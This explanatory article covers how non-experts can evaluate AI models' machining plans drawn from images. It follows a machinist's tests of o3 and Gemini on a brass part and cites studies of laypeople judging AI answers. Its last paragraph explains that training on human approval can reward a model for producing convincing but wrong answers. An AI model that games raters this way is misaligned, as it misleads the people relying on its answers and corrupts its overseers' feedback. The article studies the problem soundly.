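# Judging AI answers to engineering questions about images without expertise in the field

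## What does checking an engineering answer about an image involve?

A multimodal reasoning model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and works through intermediate steps before it answers. Someone might give it a photograph or drawing of a metal part, ask how to make the part, and get back a page of tools, speeds and clamping instructions. Checking that page means finding out whether a workshop that followed it would produce the part. A machinist can often tell by reading it, but a non-expert, meaning anyone without the specialist knowledge the answer calls for, mostly can't. This difficulty came up in public in April 2025, when someone with no machining experience posted an answer by OpenAI's model o3 and a machinist then assessed it.

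### What the model does with the picture

*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) explains that a model that processes an image in a single pass has to guess at any fine detail it missed, such as the serial number on a microchip. Newer models can look again. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 could use tools while reasoning to crop or rotate an uploaded image or enlarge part of it, then continue from the result. Google's version runs as a loop. The model drafts a plan from the question and the image, then writes and runs a short program that crops, rotates or annotates the image. The altered image is added to the model's input, and the model inspects it before answering.

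Both descriptions come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI concedes that a model can crop and zoom sensibly and still misread the image in basic ways, and that it may reason differently each time it tries the same problem, sometimes reaching a wrong result. Enlarging an image only makes it more legible. A blurred "±0.002" becomes readable, but working out which edge of the part it applies to takes some knowledge of how drawings work.

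### The drawing, the machines and an example part

An engineering drawing fixes a part's shape, dimensions and permitted deviations by agreed conventions. According to the U.S. Army's *Fundamentals of Machine Tools* (1996), a training circular, a drawing of a single part usually has two or more straight-on views and a title box with the part's name, the scale and the material. Machinists take sizes from the written figures and never lay a ruler on the print, because paper stretches and copies pick up scaling errors. Nobody can cut metal to an exact size either, so the designer adds a tolerance, the permitted deviation of a dimension from its stated value. (The Army uses the word for the full width of the permitted band, so that ±0.002 inch makes a tolerance of 0.004.)

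Small print on a drawing can change what a feature requires. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer's account of testing AI models, Andy gives the example of a thread with a nominal diameter of 10 mm. The machinist should turn it slightly under 10 mm because the title block calls for a particular class of fit and threads swell as the tool cuts them. No note next to the thread would alert a reader to this.

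Suppose the drawing shows an aluminium pin with a head at one end. The pin is 3.00 inches long, including a head 0.50 inch across and 0.50 inch long, which leaves 2.50 inches of shank. The shank is 0.250 inch across, a little thinner than a pencil, and the drawing has ±0.002 beside that figure. A small hole runs crosswise through the shank, a quarter of an inch from the tip.

A workshop would start with stock, the raw material, which for this pin could be a round aluminium bar five-eighths of an inch thick. Most of the work happens on a lathe, a machine that spins the workpiece while a tool moves against it. Turning reduces the bar to the right diameter, and parting off separates the finished pin from the rest of the bar. Workholding is how the machinist clamps the part during these operations. A lathe may grip the bar in a chuck, which has jaws, or in a collet, a slotted metal sleeve that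 closes around it. The U.S. Army's *Lathes*, a chapter of the same circular, recommends the collet chuck as the most accurate way to hold small work.

The tailstock, at the far end of the lathe, can support the free end of a long part with a pointed centre that fits into a small hole in the part's end face. A long, thin part without enough support bends away from the tool or vibrates against it. This vibration, called chatter, spoils the surface and the dimensions.

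The crosswise hole requires a different machine. The University of Toronto's *Module 2 The Mill* (2016) defines milling as moving the workpiece past a rotating tool. On a 3-axis mill, the table moves in two horizontal directions and the tool moves up and down, so the mill can also hold the pin still and drill it. A machining plan lists, in order, the operations, tools and clamping positions used to cut the part from the stock.

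### Four layers of an answer

An answer about the pin contains four kinds of claim, which need different checkers. The four kinds form layers, each depending on the ones below it.

The most basic check is whether the answer correctly describes what the image shows. For example, an answer might say that a hole runs down the length of a pin when the drawing shows one crossing the shank near the tip. Anyone with the drawing, some patience and a key to the conventions can check claims like this. Without knowing that a dashed line marks a hidden edge, a non-expert may be unable to tell a hole that goes right through from a shallow dimple. A non-expert may also not know what to look for. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen, an AI researcher who has machined prototype rocket-engine parts, points out that machinists look for the small radius in an inside corner by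 habit, since it affects the choice of cutter. A non-expert comparing an answer with the drawing could easily overlook that radius in both.

Arithmetic and internal consistency come next, and a calculator is enough for most of it. Take the lathe's rotation speed. Cutting speed is the length of workpiece surface that passes the tool each minute, and the U.S. Army chapter converts it into revolutions per minute like this:

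RPM = (12 × S) / (3.1416 × D), which shops shorten to RPM = (4 × S) / D

Here S is the cutting speed in feet per minute and D is the diameter in inches. The chapter's worked example is half-inch aluminium at 200 feet per minute, which gives 1,600 revolutions per minute. At the same cutting speed, the quarter-inch shank needs 3,200. A non-expert can therefore find out in a minute that an answer is wrong if it halves the spindle speed to 800 because the shank is half as thick as the head. The unshortened formula gives about 3,056, and the difference from 3,200 should not count as an error. A non-expert can't use the formula to check whether 200 feet per minute was a sensible cutting speed.

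The third layer is rules and standards, where the checker needs the right document. Under the Army's convention, a dimension with two decimal places and no tolerance of its own may vary by 0.010 inch, and one with three places by 0.005. So "a pin 2.995 inches long passes" is right. "A shank of 0.254 inch passes, because three decimal places allow 0.005" is wrong because the designer wrote ±0.002 beside the shank dimension, which overrides the default. The wrong answer cites a real rule correctly, so a non-expert who looked it up might stop checking there. A drawing made to ISO 2768, the international standard for general tolerances, takes its defaults from that standard instead, so the checker also has to know which document governs. It is even harder to notice an applicable rule that the answer omits.

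The top layer is practical judgement about forces, access and the order of work. An example of a correct statement is "The shank is ten times as long as it is thick, so the plan must include some way to stop it bending." An example of a wrong one is the advice to grip the last half inch of the shank in a collet block, a housing that holds a collet in the mill's vice, and to rotate the block until the hole position faces the drill. The hole position is a quarter of an inch from the tip, so it stays inside the block however the block is turned, and the drill can't reach it. Karvonen describes the same mistake on a small brass part. An outsider might well catch it by sketching the setup.

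Forces are much harder to judge without expertise, because the published rules of thumb give only a rough warning. *Finding the right support in long-part turning* (Luminoso, 2024) asked people at machine-tool makers when a part needs support. One put the threshold at a length of about 2.5 times the diameter, while others would sometimes go to 5 without support. Karvonen uses 3. At 10, the pin exceeds all these limits, but they don't settle what to do about it. The obvious remedy is the tailstock, which presses along the axis of the part to steady it. Karvonen warns that this pressure can bow a slender piece of soft brass. Whether it would bow a quarter-inch aluminium shank depends on how hard the operator presses and how heavy the cut is, which a machinist judges from experience. Checking this layer requires either experience of similar work or cutting the part and measuring it.

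Some claims involve two layers. Andy once offered models a bar that was long enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and parting it off, which is too little. A 3.20-inch bar would pose nearly the same problem for the 3.00-inch pin. Anyone can work out that 0.20 inches is left over, but it takes shop knowledge to see that this is too short.

### How an error spreads

Suppose the model mistakes the head's diameter in the drawing, 0.50 inch, for the shank's. It computes a speed of 1,600 revolutions per minute, which is correct for half an inch. It then divides 2.50 by 0.50 and finds that the shank is five times as long as it is thick. It therefore leaves out the tailstock, which is defensible because some of the practitioners in Luminoso's article would turn that shape without support. The workshop ends up making the shank twice as thick as the customer wanted, yet a checker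 who went through only the calculations would find nothing wrong.

The order of checking matters because a calculation based on a misread dimension is useless, even if the calculation itself is correct. If the drawing was read correctly but the choice of clamp is bad, a machinist could replace the clamp and still use the reading.

A mistake early in the plan can also cause errors in later steps. Andy notes that if the operator forgets to reset the lathe's digital position readout at the right moment, all the later dimensions come out wrong. If the plan omits tailstock support where the part needs it, the part deflects and the diameters that follow are off too. The number of correct statements in an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the plan works, because a single early omission can ruin otherwise sound instructions.

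### Several right plans

A drawing specifies the finished part but usually lets the machinist decide how to make it. In the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering in 2002, Kip Hanson described several ways to turn a steel shaft 3½ inches long and ⅜ inch thick, nearly as slender as the pin. A Swiss-style lathe handles such parts easily but is expensive. An ordinary lathe with a tailstock will do if the customer allows a centre hole in the end of the shaft. Otherwise, the shop can buy a programmable support to steady the work, or borrow a box tool, whose rollers hold the part against the cutter. It can also mount two tools on opposite sides of the bar, with one roughing just ahead of the other. The pin's shank falls within the size limits Hanson gives for these methods. The best method depends on what equipment the shop already has and how many pins it needs.

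Competent sources can appear to contradict each other. The Army's chapter calls for heavy roughing cuts followed by a light finishing cut, a light feed on slender work, and a shallower cut if chatter appears. For a slender part, Karvonen prefers nearly the reverse. He starts with a bar far thicker than the part, three-quarters of an inch for a finished diameter of three-sixteenths, and cuts to final size in one deep pass, so that the thick uncut bar supports the metal where the tool is working. A careful non-expert who checked this plan against the Army manual would mark it wrong. But the manual describes its guidelines as general and open to change as conditions dictate, and Karvonen has used his method several times.

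The same caution applies to a reference answer, which an expert sets in advance for comparison with the model's answer. If a plan uses a four-jaw chuck where the reference uses a three-jaw one, Andy says it still produces the part and just takes longer to set up. Experts who grade by a mark scheme, a written list of criteria that an answer meets or fails, also have to allow for such differences. The checker still has to ask whether a departure from the reference would stop the part from coming out within tolerance, and that question usually belongs to the top layer.

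### Producing an answer and recognising one

Being unable to work out an answer is different from being unable to check it, though the two are easily confused. Someone who doesn't know a padlock's combination can still recognise the right one, because the lock opens. A non-expert can check parts of an engineering answer in the same way. Someone who could never have come up with 3,200 revolutions per minute can confirm the number by putting it into the formula. Someone who could never have designed the clamping may still see, once they draw it, that the block covers the hole.

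A non-expert is usually worse off with the slender shank. They can't devise a way to support it or tell a good way from a bad one even when shown both, since the two plans may be worded in the same vocabulary and with equal confidence. The danger is then false acceptance, in which the evaluator passes a wrong answer as right. Cutting the pin and measuring it would provide a check similar to the padlock test, but this takes a machine and someone able to run it, and mistakes can be costly. Karvonen says his own early errors caused thousands of dollars in damage.

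A non-expert who has a correct answer for reference can still be unable to judge a different one. For example, someone given Karvonen's deep-cut plan for making the pin can't tell whether a model's plan that uses a tailstock and several lighter passes would also work.

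## What happened when a non-machinist tested o3 on a machining problem?

Karvonen had been giving AI models the same machining problem since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He showed each model a picture of a small brass part, supplied dimensions, and asked for a detailed plan to make it on two computer-controlled machines, a 3-axis mill and a 2-axis lathe. (The lathe's tool moves along the part and in towards its centre line.) When he published his results in April 2025, he linked to the prompt, the models' plans and his own plan.

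The brass part resembles the aluminium pin but is thinner and more complicated. It is 2.000 inches long and 3/16 inch thick, with threads and ends of different diameters. It has two flats (faces milled into the round surface) exactly opposite each other. A small hole runs crosswise very close to a shoulder, the step where the part gets thicker. According to Karvonen, most machinists in a prototype shop would call the job routine. It takes standard turning and milling, with several changes of clamping, and is much simpler than the average component at the two shops where he worked.

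### The results before o3

Most of the models failed before they got to the machining. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1-pro never gave Karvonen a reasonable description of the part. They left out the flats or the holes, and sometimes added a hole running down its length. He had seen essentially no improvement in this from either company in two years.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. In about one attempt in four, it identified most of the major features without inventing any, and it sometimes identified that the two flats were directly opposite each other, which Karvonen has to look closely to see. In other attempts it described only one flat, a slot that wasn't there, or two sets of threaded holes crossing a part too thin to hold the threads. It never identified the small radius in the corners of the flats.

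Because of this difference, Karvonen thought only Gemini's plans were worth reviewing in detail. When a model has misread the part, a reader can't tell from the plan alone whether its mistakes come from the misreading or from poor knowledge of machining. Gemini's better attempts removed most of that doubt, but the plans were still full of practical mistakes. Gemini most often proposed clamping the part in the collet block that covers the place where the hole should go. The models readily supplied textbook information such as cutting speeds but got important practical details wrong. Karvonen compared them to "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge but doesn't know what they're talking about".

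Karvonen also says that many of these models score as well as some human experts, or better, on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that come with images. He gives no figures, but this is easy to reconcile with the machining result. Most MMMU questions are multiple-choice, so the options narrow down what the model has to look for, and anyone with an answer key can mark the answer. Karvonen's prompt offers no options, so the model has to decide which features matter, find all of them, and then write a plan whose steps depend on having found them. A non-expert would therefore learn little from a model's MMMU score about whether to trust its machining plan.

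### The o3 answer and the machinist's reply

OpenAI released o3 in the same month. In the announcement, quoted in the AI blogger Zvi's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, OpenAI described models that reason deeply about visual inputs and decide for themselves when to use their tools, typically answering in under a minute. On the day of the release, a reader of Karvonen's article commented that OpenAI's demonstration of o3 working with images had impressed them, and that they had run Karvonen's prompt on it. They said they lacked the machining experience to evaluate the answer quickly, so they were posting it in case anyone else wanted to.

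The commenter did not claim that the answer was good. They could have compared it with Karvonen's own plan, which he had linked in the same appendix as the prompt, but they would not have been able to tell which differences mattered.

Karvonen replied that he had also tested o3 and that its vision looked better than Gemini's. o3 missed the second flat but identified the different diameters of the two ends. He was impressed that it also identified the groove behind the larger thread, which gives the threading tool room to stop. It also flagged the danger of chatter, which Gemini had consistently missed unless he asked about it.

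The plan contained several steps that nobody could carry out. In one, o3 planned to enclose 2.2 inches of the part in the collet and then face it, which means cutting across the end to make it flat, to its finished length of 2.000 inches. The tool would have to cut 0.2 inch inside the collet. For the second lathe operation, o3 planned to clamp the part by its threads, although holding it by the main diameter would have been simpler and more rigid. Karvonen wrote that he now felt more confident in his article's argument.

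In his reply, he wrote that he had "also tested" o3, so the errors he lists may come from his own run and not from the answer the commenter posted. o3 doesn't always reason the same way twice. If the two answers differed, the commenter got an expert's opinion of o3 but never found out whether the posted answer was right.

### Which errors a careful outsider could have found

Karvonen's article and his reply together describe more than a dozen errors. The table below sorts eight of them by the four layers. The outsider in the last column is a non-expert who has the picture, a calculator, a pencil and an evening to look up unfamiliar terms.

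| Error | Model | Layer | Could the outsider find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the second flat | o3 | What the image shows | Yes, by looking closely |
| Adds a hole down the length of the part | Models other than Gemini | What the image shows | Yes |
| Encloses 2.2 inches in the collet, then faces to 2.000 | o3 | Consistency and practical judgement | Yes, by subtraction |
| Overlooks how slender the part is | Gemini | Rules | Only if they know the rule of thumb |
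| Uses a spot drill that hits the shoulder | Gemini | Practical judgement | Possibly, with a scale sketch |
| Clamps the part by its threads | o3 and Gemini | Practical judgement | They might suspect it |
| Turns a square shoulder right beside the collet | Gemini | Practical judgement | No |
| Measures lengths from the raw end of the bar | Gemini | Practical judgement | No |

The invented hole is the easier of the two image errors to catch, because o3's answer mentions it and an outsider can check the picture for it. To notice that o3 left out the flat, they would have to list the part's features before reading o3's description, and look closely enough to include a flat that Karvonen says is hard to see.

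The collet error is easier to find than most clamping errors because it also involves arithmetic. A published example would also help an outsider find it. In the University of Florida's *Lathe Practice Part*, an exercise for engineering students, the student clamps a bar roughly 3½ inches long with 3 inches sticking out of the chuck. That bar is an inch thick, so its proportions wouldn't suit a slender brass part. But an outsider would see that the metal to be cut stays outside the clamp in the exercise, whereas o3's step puts the whole finished length inside it.

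None of the eight errors breaks a written standard. The closest is Gemini's failure to notice how slender the part is, which goes against a rule of thumb. Dividing 2.000 by 3/16 gives 10.7, far above Karvonen's limit of 3. An outsider could easily do this division, but wouldn't be prompted to by a plan that doesn't mention how slender the part is.

A spot drill is a short, stiff drill that makes a small dimple so that the next drill doesn't wander. Gemini often suggested one a quarter or half an inch wide. A quarter-inch drill extends an eighth of an inch to either side of its centre, so it will hit a tall enough shoulder that is closer than that. An outsider could discover this by drawing the drill to scale beside the shoulder, but they would first have to think of the drill as an object that takes up space. Even machinists can forget this, and Karvonen has run into this exact problem himself.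 He says the same kind of oversight on larger parts has caused crashes that needed major repairs.

Clamping on threads sounds risky to anyone who has damaged a screw. But Gemini, which made the same suggestion, added that thin strips of metal called shim stock would protect the threads, and an outsider would probably find that reassuring. Karvonen rejects the idea because these brass threads are too fragile even with the strips. Someone would need to know how much force the threads can take to make that judgment.

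The last two errors look like ordinary instructions. An ordinary turning tool is the wrong shape to reach into a square corner right beside the collet. A machinist would use a grooving tool, which pushes harder on the work and may bend it, or a back-turning tool, which cuts from behind and often needs more of the part sticking out. An outsider who read "turn the small diameter near the collet" would have no reason to question it. The other error is in the zero point, from which a computer-controlled machine measures its positions. In some plans Gemini set it on the raw end of the bar, but precise work needs a surface that the machinist has already cut. Those plans include a step for setting the zero, so they look complete to an outsider.

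These verdicts probably overstate the outsider's ability to spot the conflict. Karvonen put the 2.2 and the 2.000 in the same sentence and explained why they conflict. In a long answer, the two numbers would be surrounded by many others, and the reader would have to realise that both describe positions along the same piece of brass.

Even so, a single impossible step is enough to reject a plan as written, and an outsider could find one in o3's plan. Accepting a plan is much riskier. If the outsider spotted the missing flat and the collet step and asked o3 to correct both, the new plan could still clamp the part by its threads, and the outsider would trust it more than the original.

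### Two bad plans and the level of detail

Overall, Karvonen thought o3's plan was a bit worse than Gemini's, but he found them hard to compare because both contained several egregious errors. Knowing that both plans would fail didn't help him decide which was worse.

Comparing the plans is hard partly because there are several reasonable ways to do it. o3 wins on the accuracy of its reading and on chatter. If we compare how much a machinist would have to change, the collet step might matter little, because the machinist could pull the part further out before facing it, while a plan that never considered how slender the part is might need rethinking from the start. If we compare possible damage, running a tool into a steel collet is worse than wasting a piece of brass. Karvonen didn't say how he weighed these factors, and another machinist could weigh them differently while agreeing with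 him about every error.

The number of errors isn't a fair measure either. When Karvonen asked a model for more detail about a step that looked reasonable, it would start making many egregious errors. He concluded that how bad a plan looks depends largely on how much detail the model gives.

If o3 had described the collet step only as "hold the part in a collet and face it to length", a machinist would have found it sensible and worked out the grip without thinking about it. But o3 gave a figure of 2.2 inches, which made its mistake visible. A model with the same misunderstanding could have written the vaguer sentence.

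A vague plan also leaves more work to whoever carries it out. Karvonen points out that just choosing a cutting tool means considering the radius of its tip, its coating, its stiffness and whether its holder will hit the part, and improving one of these can make another worse. Filling in such details takes machining experience, so the plan with the fewest visible errors may be the least useful to a non-expert. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator would have to ask both for the same details, such as the length gripped, the length left sticking out and the surface the machine measures from.

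### Did the prompt ask for too much at once?

Another reader thought the test put too much into a single request. This reader had tried using a model to read tolerance symbols from test drawings published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. Asking for all the symbols on a page failed completely. Asking for five to eight at a time gave reasonable results, and asking for one at a time, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was about 90% accurate. The reader suggested dividing the machining problem into seven steps, asking about each separately, and having the model combine the answers.

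These figures are informal, but they make it plausible that Karvonen's single prompt understated what the models could see. The case is weaker for the rest of the plan, because the steps of a machining plan constrain each other, whereas a model can read one tolerance symbol without reading the others. Gripping 2.2 inches of a bar and facing a part to 2.000 inches may each be fine, but doing both to the same part in the same setup is a mistake, and a model that dealt with each step in isolation could easily miss it. An accuracy of 90% is also low for a long list. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten items all right is about 35% (0.9^10).

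A third reader argued that a real manufacturing system would pair the language model with a powerful separate vision model that would examine many images step by step, so only the reasoning errors in Karvonen's test would matter. Karvonen replied that he didn't think image understanding was the bottleneck. He thought o3 and o4-mini-high, another OpenAI model, had almost good enough vision for this part but still failed badly at the physical reasoning.

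Karvonen's experience with follow-up questions is also some evidence against the seven-step proposal, since narrower questions brought out more errors. Andy found in his 2026 lathe-planning test that letting models review their own plans didn't improve their scores. Neither result is conclusive. Asking for more detail makes the model produce new claims, any of which may be wrong. The seven-step version would ask for the same claims as the original prompt but let the model concentrate on each one, so it might still do better.

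### One part and one grader

The evidence from 2025 comes from one part and one machinist. Karvonen doesn't say how many attempts "one out of four" is based on, so it could mean two in eight or ten in forty. He reports no plans by other machinists, so his statement that most would find the job routine rests on his own experience. He also knew which model had written each plan, and before he tested o3 he had already argued publicly that such models fail at physical reasoning. A stricter test would have had several machinists judge a mix of human and AI plans without knowing which was which.

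Karvonen's expectations matter more for some findings than others. Anyone can confirm that 2.2 is more than 2.000. His view that o3's plan was a bit worse than Gemini's, which he presented as tentative, could much more easily have been influenced by what he expected. His assessment of the thread clamping is somewhere in between, because he gave specific reasons but it takes another machinist to judge them. A machinist could check his work using the prompt and original plans, which he linked to.

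### The same part in 2026

Karvonen has since tried the part on newer models, and in 2026 he reported basically no progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the newest model he names, was no improvement. DeepSeek V4-Preview did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8. Over two years, he saw some improvement in how many features the models identify, though none identifies them consistently, and little or no improvement in spatial or mechanical reasoning.

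His example is DeepSeek's plan. The model found both flats and the crosswise hole, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had mistaken for a slot. It then advised drilling the hole with the part standing perfectly upright on parallels, the flat steel bars machinists put under work in a vice. In that position the drill would enter the end of the part and run down its length, but the hole is supposed to go through from side to side. An outsider could find this error by holding a pencil upright on a table.

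These are brief reports by the same grader. Andy, using different parts and only a lathe, found that 2026 models could sometimes plan a simple part correctly. The later failures are still slightly stronger evidence than those of 2025, because by then the brass part, the prompt and Karvonen's plan had been public for more than a year and may have been in the newer models' training data.

The contrast with benchmark scores also persists. Karvonen found no improvement in Claude Fable 5's plan for making the two-inch brass part, although the model scored 88.8% on the 80 spatial reasoning questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* (2026). GPT-5.5 led with 93.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 87.5%. The question categories included how objects relate to each other and how to satisfy several constraints at once. A non-expert who saw those scores might reasonably expect the same models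 to orient the part correctly for machining.

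## Why can an unverified demonstration convince a non-expert?

The commenter who posted o3's machining plan said they couldn't judge it, but another reader might not have said so. A plan with tool sizes, spindle speeds and a warning about chatter reads like the work of someone who knows the trade, and a reader who finds nothing wrong with it may share it as proof that the model can plan machining. The plan then serves as a demonstration, meaning one or a few model answers shown as evidence of ability. It proves less the more readily the person vouching for it would also have vouched for a wrong answer.

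### What an approval is worth

An evaluator's approval works like a medical test, which sometimes comes back positive for a healthy patient. Suppose that 30% of a model's machining plans are right. A non-expert passes 90% of the right plans but also 70% of the wrong ones, since most wrong plans look fine to them. A machinist passes 95% of the right plans and 10% of the wrong ones. These are made-up numbers for illustration. Out of 1,000 plans, 300 are right and 700 wrong, and the two evaluators do as follows:

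| Evaluator | Right plans passed | Wrong plans passed | Share of passed plans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 270 of 300 | 490 of 700 | 36% |
| Machinist | 285 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 80% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(right, given a pass) = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × w)

Here b is the share of all plans that are right, r is the share of right plans the evaluator passes, and w is the share of wrong plans they pass (their false acceptance rate). When the non-expert approves a plan, the chance that it is right is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. The plan had a 30% chance of being right before anyone looked at it, so the non-expert's approval adds very little.

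Almost all the difference between the two evaluators comes from w, the rate at which they accept wrong plans. Accepting every right plan would help the non-expert little, since only 38% of the plans they accepted would be right. If they instead halved their false acceptances, from 70% to 35%, that share would rise to 52%.

The non-expert's rejections are more reliable than their acceptances. They reject 30 right plans and 210 wrong ones, so a rejected plan has about a 12% chance of being right. This fits the o3 case, where a single subtraction showed that the collet step couldn't work.

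Each additional non-expert's approval adds only a little evidence. If two non-experts approve the same plan and their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is right rises to 41%. It takes nine such approvals in a row to provide as much evidence as one machinist's approval. In practice, their mistakes won't be independent, because confident wording that persuades one reader tends to persuade others. So a post with hundreds of likes may be hardly better evidence than a post with one.

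With a better model, a non-expert's approvals are more trustworthy, mainly because more of the plans are right to begin with. If 90% of the plans were right, 92% of those the same non-expert approved would be right, compared with 90% for someone who approved every plan unread.

### Laypeople judging a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well laypeople can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 301 people online and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers. Some participants got multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and others got trivia. They read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

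The researchers scored participants by, in effect, picking one right and one wrong answer at random and measuring how often a participant had been more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 75 to 78%. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were unreliable, but little of it reached participants.

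A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in an answer after reading a long explanation than a short one, but they were no better at telling right from wrong. When they changed a model's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A machining plan gives a non-expert much more to read than these explanations did, and if the pattern carries over, the extra detail will mostly make the reader more confident.

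The models in that study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old. Later studies have looked more closely at what happens when people see an AI system's answer before settling on their own. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with help from an AI assistant. When they saw only the evidence it had gathered, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the verdict was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. Fuller kinds of help raised accuracy more when the assistant was right but reduced it when the assistant was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve.

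*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers helped them when the model was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. Splitting the question into smaller ones and leaving out the model's answers didn't produce this imbalance. Someone looking at a demonstration is in the less favourable situation because they see a finished answer before they have thought about the problem.

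Lack of expertise seems to make people more likely to follow AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored. Both groups judged tutors' responses while seeing AI suggestions. The novices followed the suggestions more, which made them more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, but they also followed it more often when it was wrong. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions, so an expert's r may be lower than the 95% in the invented example.

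In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), students new to software engineering rated 962 outputs from AI tools as they worked. They called 82.2% of the outputs perfect and found serious errors in only five. These ratings record impressions, so they don't measure how many outputs were wrong. The students were also more confident in their judgement when they saw no flaws. If some of the "perfect" outputs had hidden errors, the students would have been most confident in those mistaken ratings.

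### Engineering students looking for errors

The study closest to the machining case comes from electrical engineering. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) gave 30 Georgia Tech students an incorrect answer by OpenAI's o1 and asked them to find and explain all the errors. The students were mostly final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students on a power systems course, so they knew far more than a layperson would. They also knew the answer contained errors, which someone reading a demonstration doesn't know.

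The problem concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing useful work. The load's demand for it varied between −36 and +60 units. A designer could offset part of this demand with a permanently connected inductor and a capacitor that a switch could add to the circuit. The task was to choose both components and a rule for the switch that would minimize the largest mismatch left for the source.

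o1 chose components that cancelled the demand exactly at the two extremes, −36 and +60. This sounds sensible, and most of the arithmetic that followed was correct. But it leaves a mismatch of 48 units in the middle of the range. Cancelling the demand exactly at −12 and +36 spreads the mismatch out, so that it never exceeds 24. The answer also misstated its own worst case, giving figures of 60 and 96 although its switching rule keeps the mismatch to 48, and it claimed that no better result was possible.

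Eleven of the 30 students found all three errors. Five found two, seven found one, and seven found none. One student told the instructors that they had solved the problem before looking at o1's answer, reached the same wrong result, and then didn't know how to proceed. Solving the problem independently is normally a good check, but it fails when the person and the model make the same tempting mistake.

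The instructors had set a similar exercise in 2023 using an answer from GPT-4. That answer had nearly a dozen errors, many of them blatant, including an electrical value a thousand times too large. Twenty-one of 28 students found all or nearly all of the errors. The problem and the students were different, so the two exercises don't measure a trend, but they show how a stronger model's answers could be harder to check. In the formula, b goes up because more answers are right, but w may also go up because the remaining errors are subtle.

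At the end of the 2025 course, Talkington and Molzahn tried both problems on o3, and its solutions were essentially correct. A student who trusted o3 on this circuit would have been right. But the same model's machining plan called for facing a brass part that was still buried in the collet.

Correct arithmetic is especially persuasive because it is the part of an answer that many readers can check. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems with no possible solution, each paired with a solvable version. According to the paper, a careful calculation can still mislead an engineer, since a plain numerical answer to such a problem describes a state that can't exist. A non-expert with a calculator could still confirm every step of the arithmetic.

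### What a specialist notices

An outsider can sense that something is missing without knowing what. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists evaluated a model's answers about their own papers. One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The model answered that the test had gone well, with only 8 of 185 microphones needing replacement.

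The team's model developer, a specialist in language technology, noted that the answer lacked detail and crucial information. The domain expert could identify the specific problems, which the answer itself would not have revealed. The answer left out the main test of the array, which had shown the engineers most of what they later improved, and it confused the order of the tests.

One general explanation is that novices look at the surface of a problem while experts look at its underlying structure. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, drawing on older psychological research. A novice reading medical advice might go by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it got the urgency right. The paper doesn't test this claim about novices, and the company behind it benefits if readers accept the claim, because it builds evaluation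 systems from expert judgement. But the claim fits the finding that longer explanations made laypeople more confident.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors, though. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A machinist who passed 45% of wrong plans, as these experts did with four-point errors, would raise the 30% in the invented example only to about 48%. Machinists may well do better, because a tool hitting a clamp is a clearer error than a disputed rating of a lesson. But the 80% in the table assumes an expert who catches nine out of ten wrong plans.

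### Choosing the best of several attempts

The evaluator has seen only one answer. A model's answers vary between tries, so someone preparing a demonstration can ask the same question several times and post the answer that looks best.

Gemini gave a decent description of Karvonen's brass part in about one attempt in four. At a success rate of 25%, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%, which sounds like a good reason to try five times.

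A batch of answers only helps someone who can recognise a good one. If an answer's appearance is unrelated to its correctness, the best-looking answer still has just a 25% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the person would pass 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and picks at random from those they would pass. The chance is then 30%. About three-quarters of the batches contain a good answer, but the posted answer is usually wrong.

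Looks can also point the wrong way. A non-expert who discards plans with visible mistakes may end up favouring the vaguest one.

Assuming that the attempts are independent is also generous, because all five use the same image, and a feature that is hard to see once will probably be hard to see every time. Gemini never found the small radius in the corners of the flats on the brass part. If a successful plan needed that radius, asking again would not have produced one.

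The audience for a demonstration usually doesn't know how many attempts were made. Even when each person tries only once, people tend to share the impressive results. If a thousand people test a model and the twenty most pleased post their answers, readers of those posts see a heavily selected sample, although nobody who posted did anything misleading.

### Training that rewards approval

Training can also select for answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters sometimes approve convincing but wrong answers, the training can reward the model for producing them.

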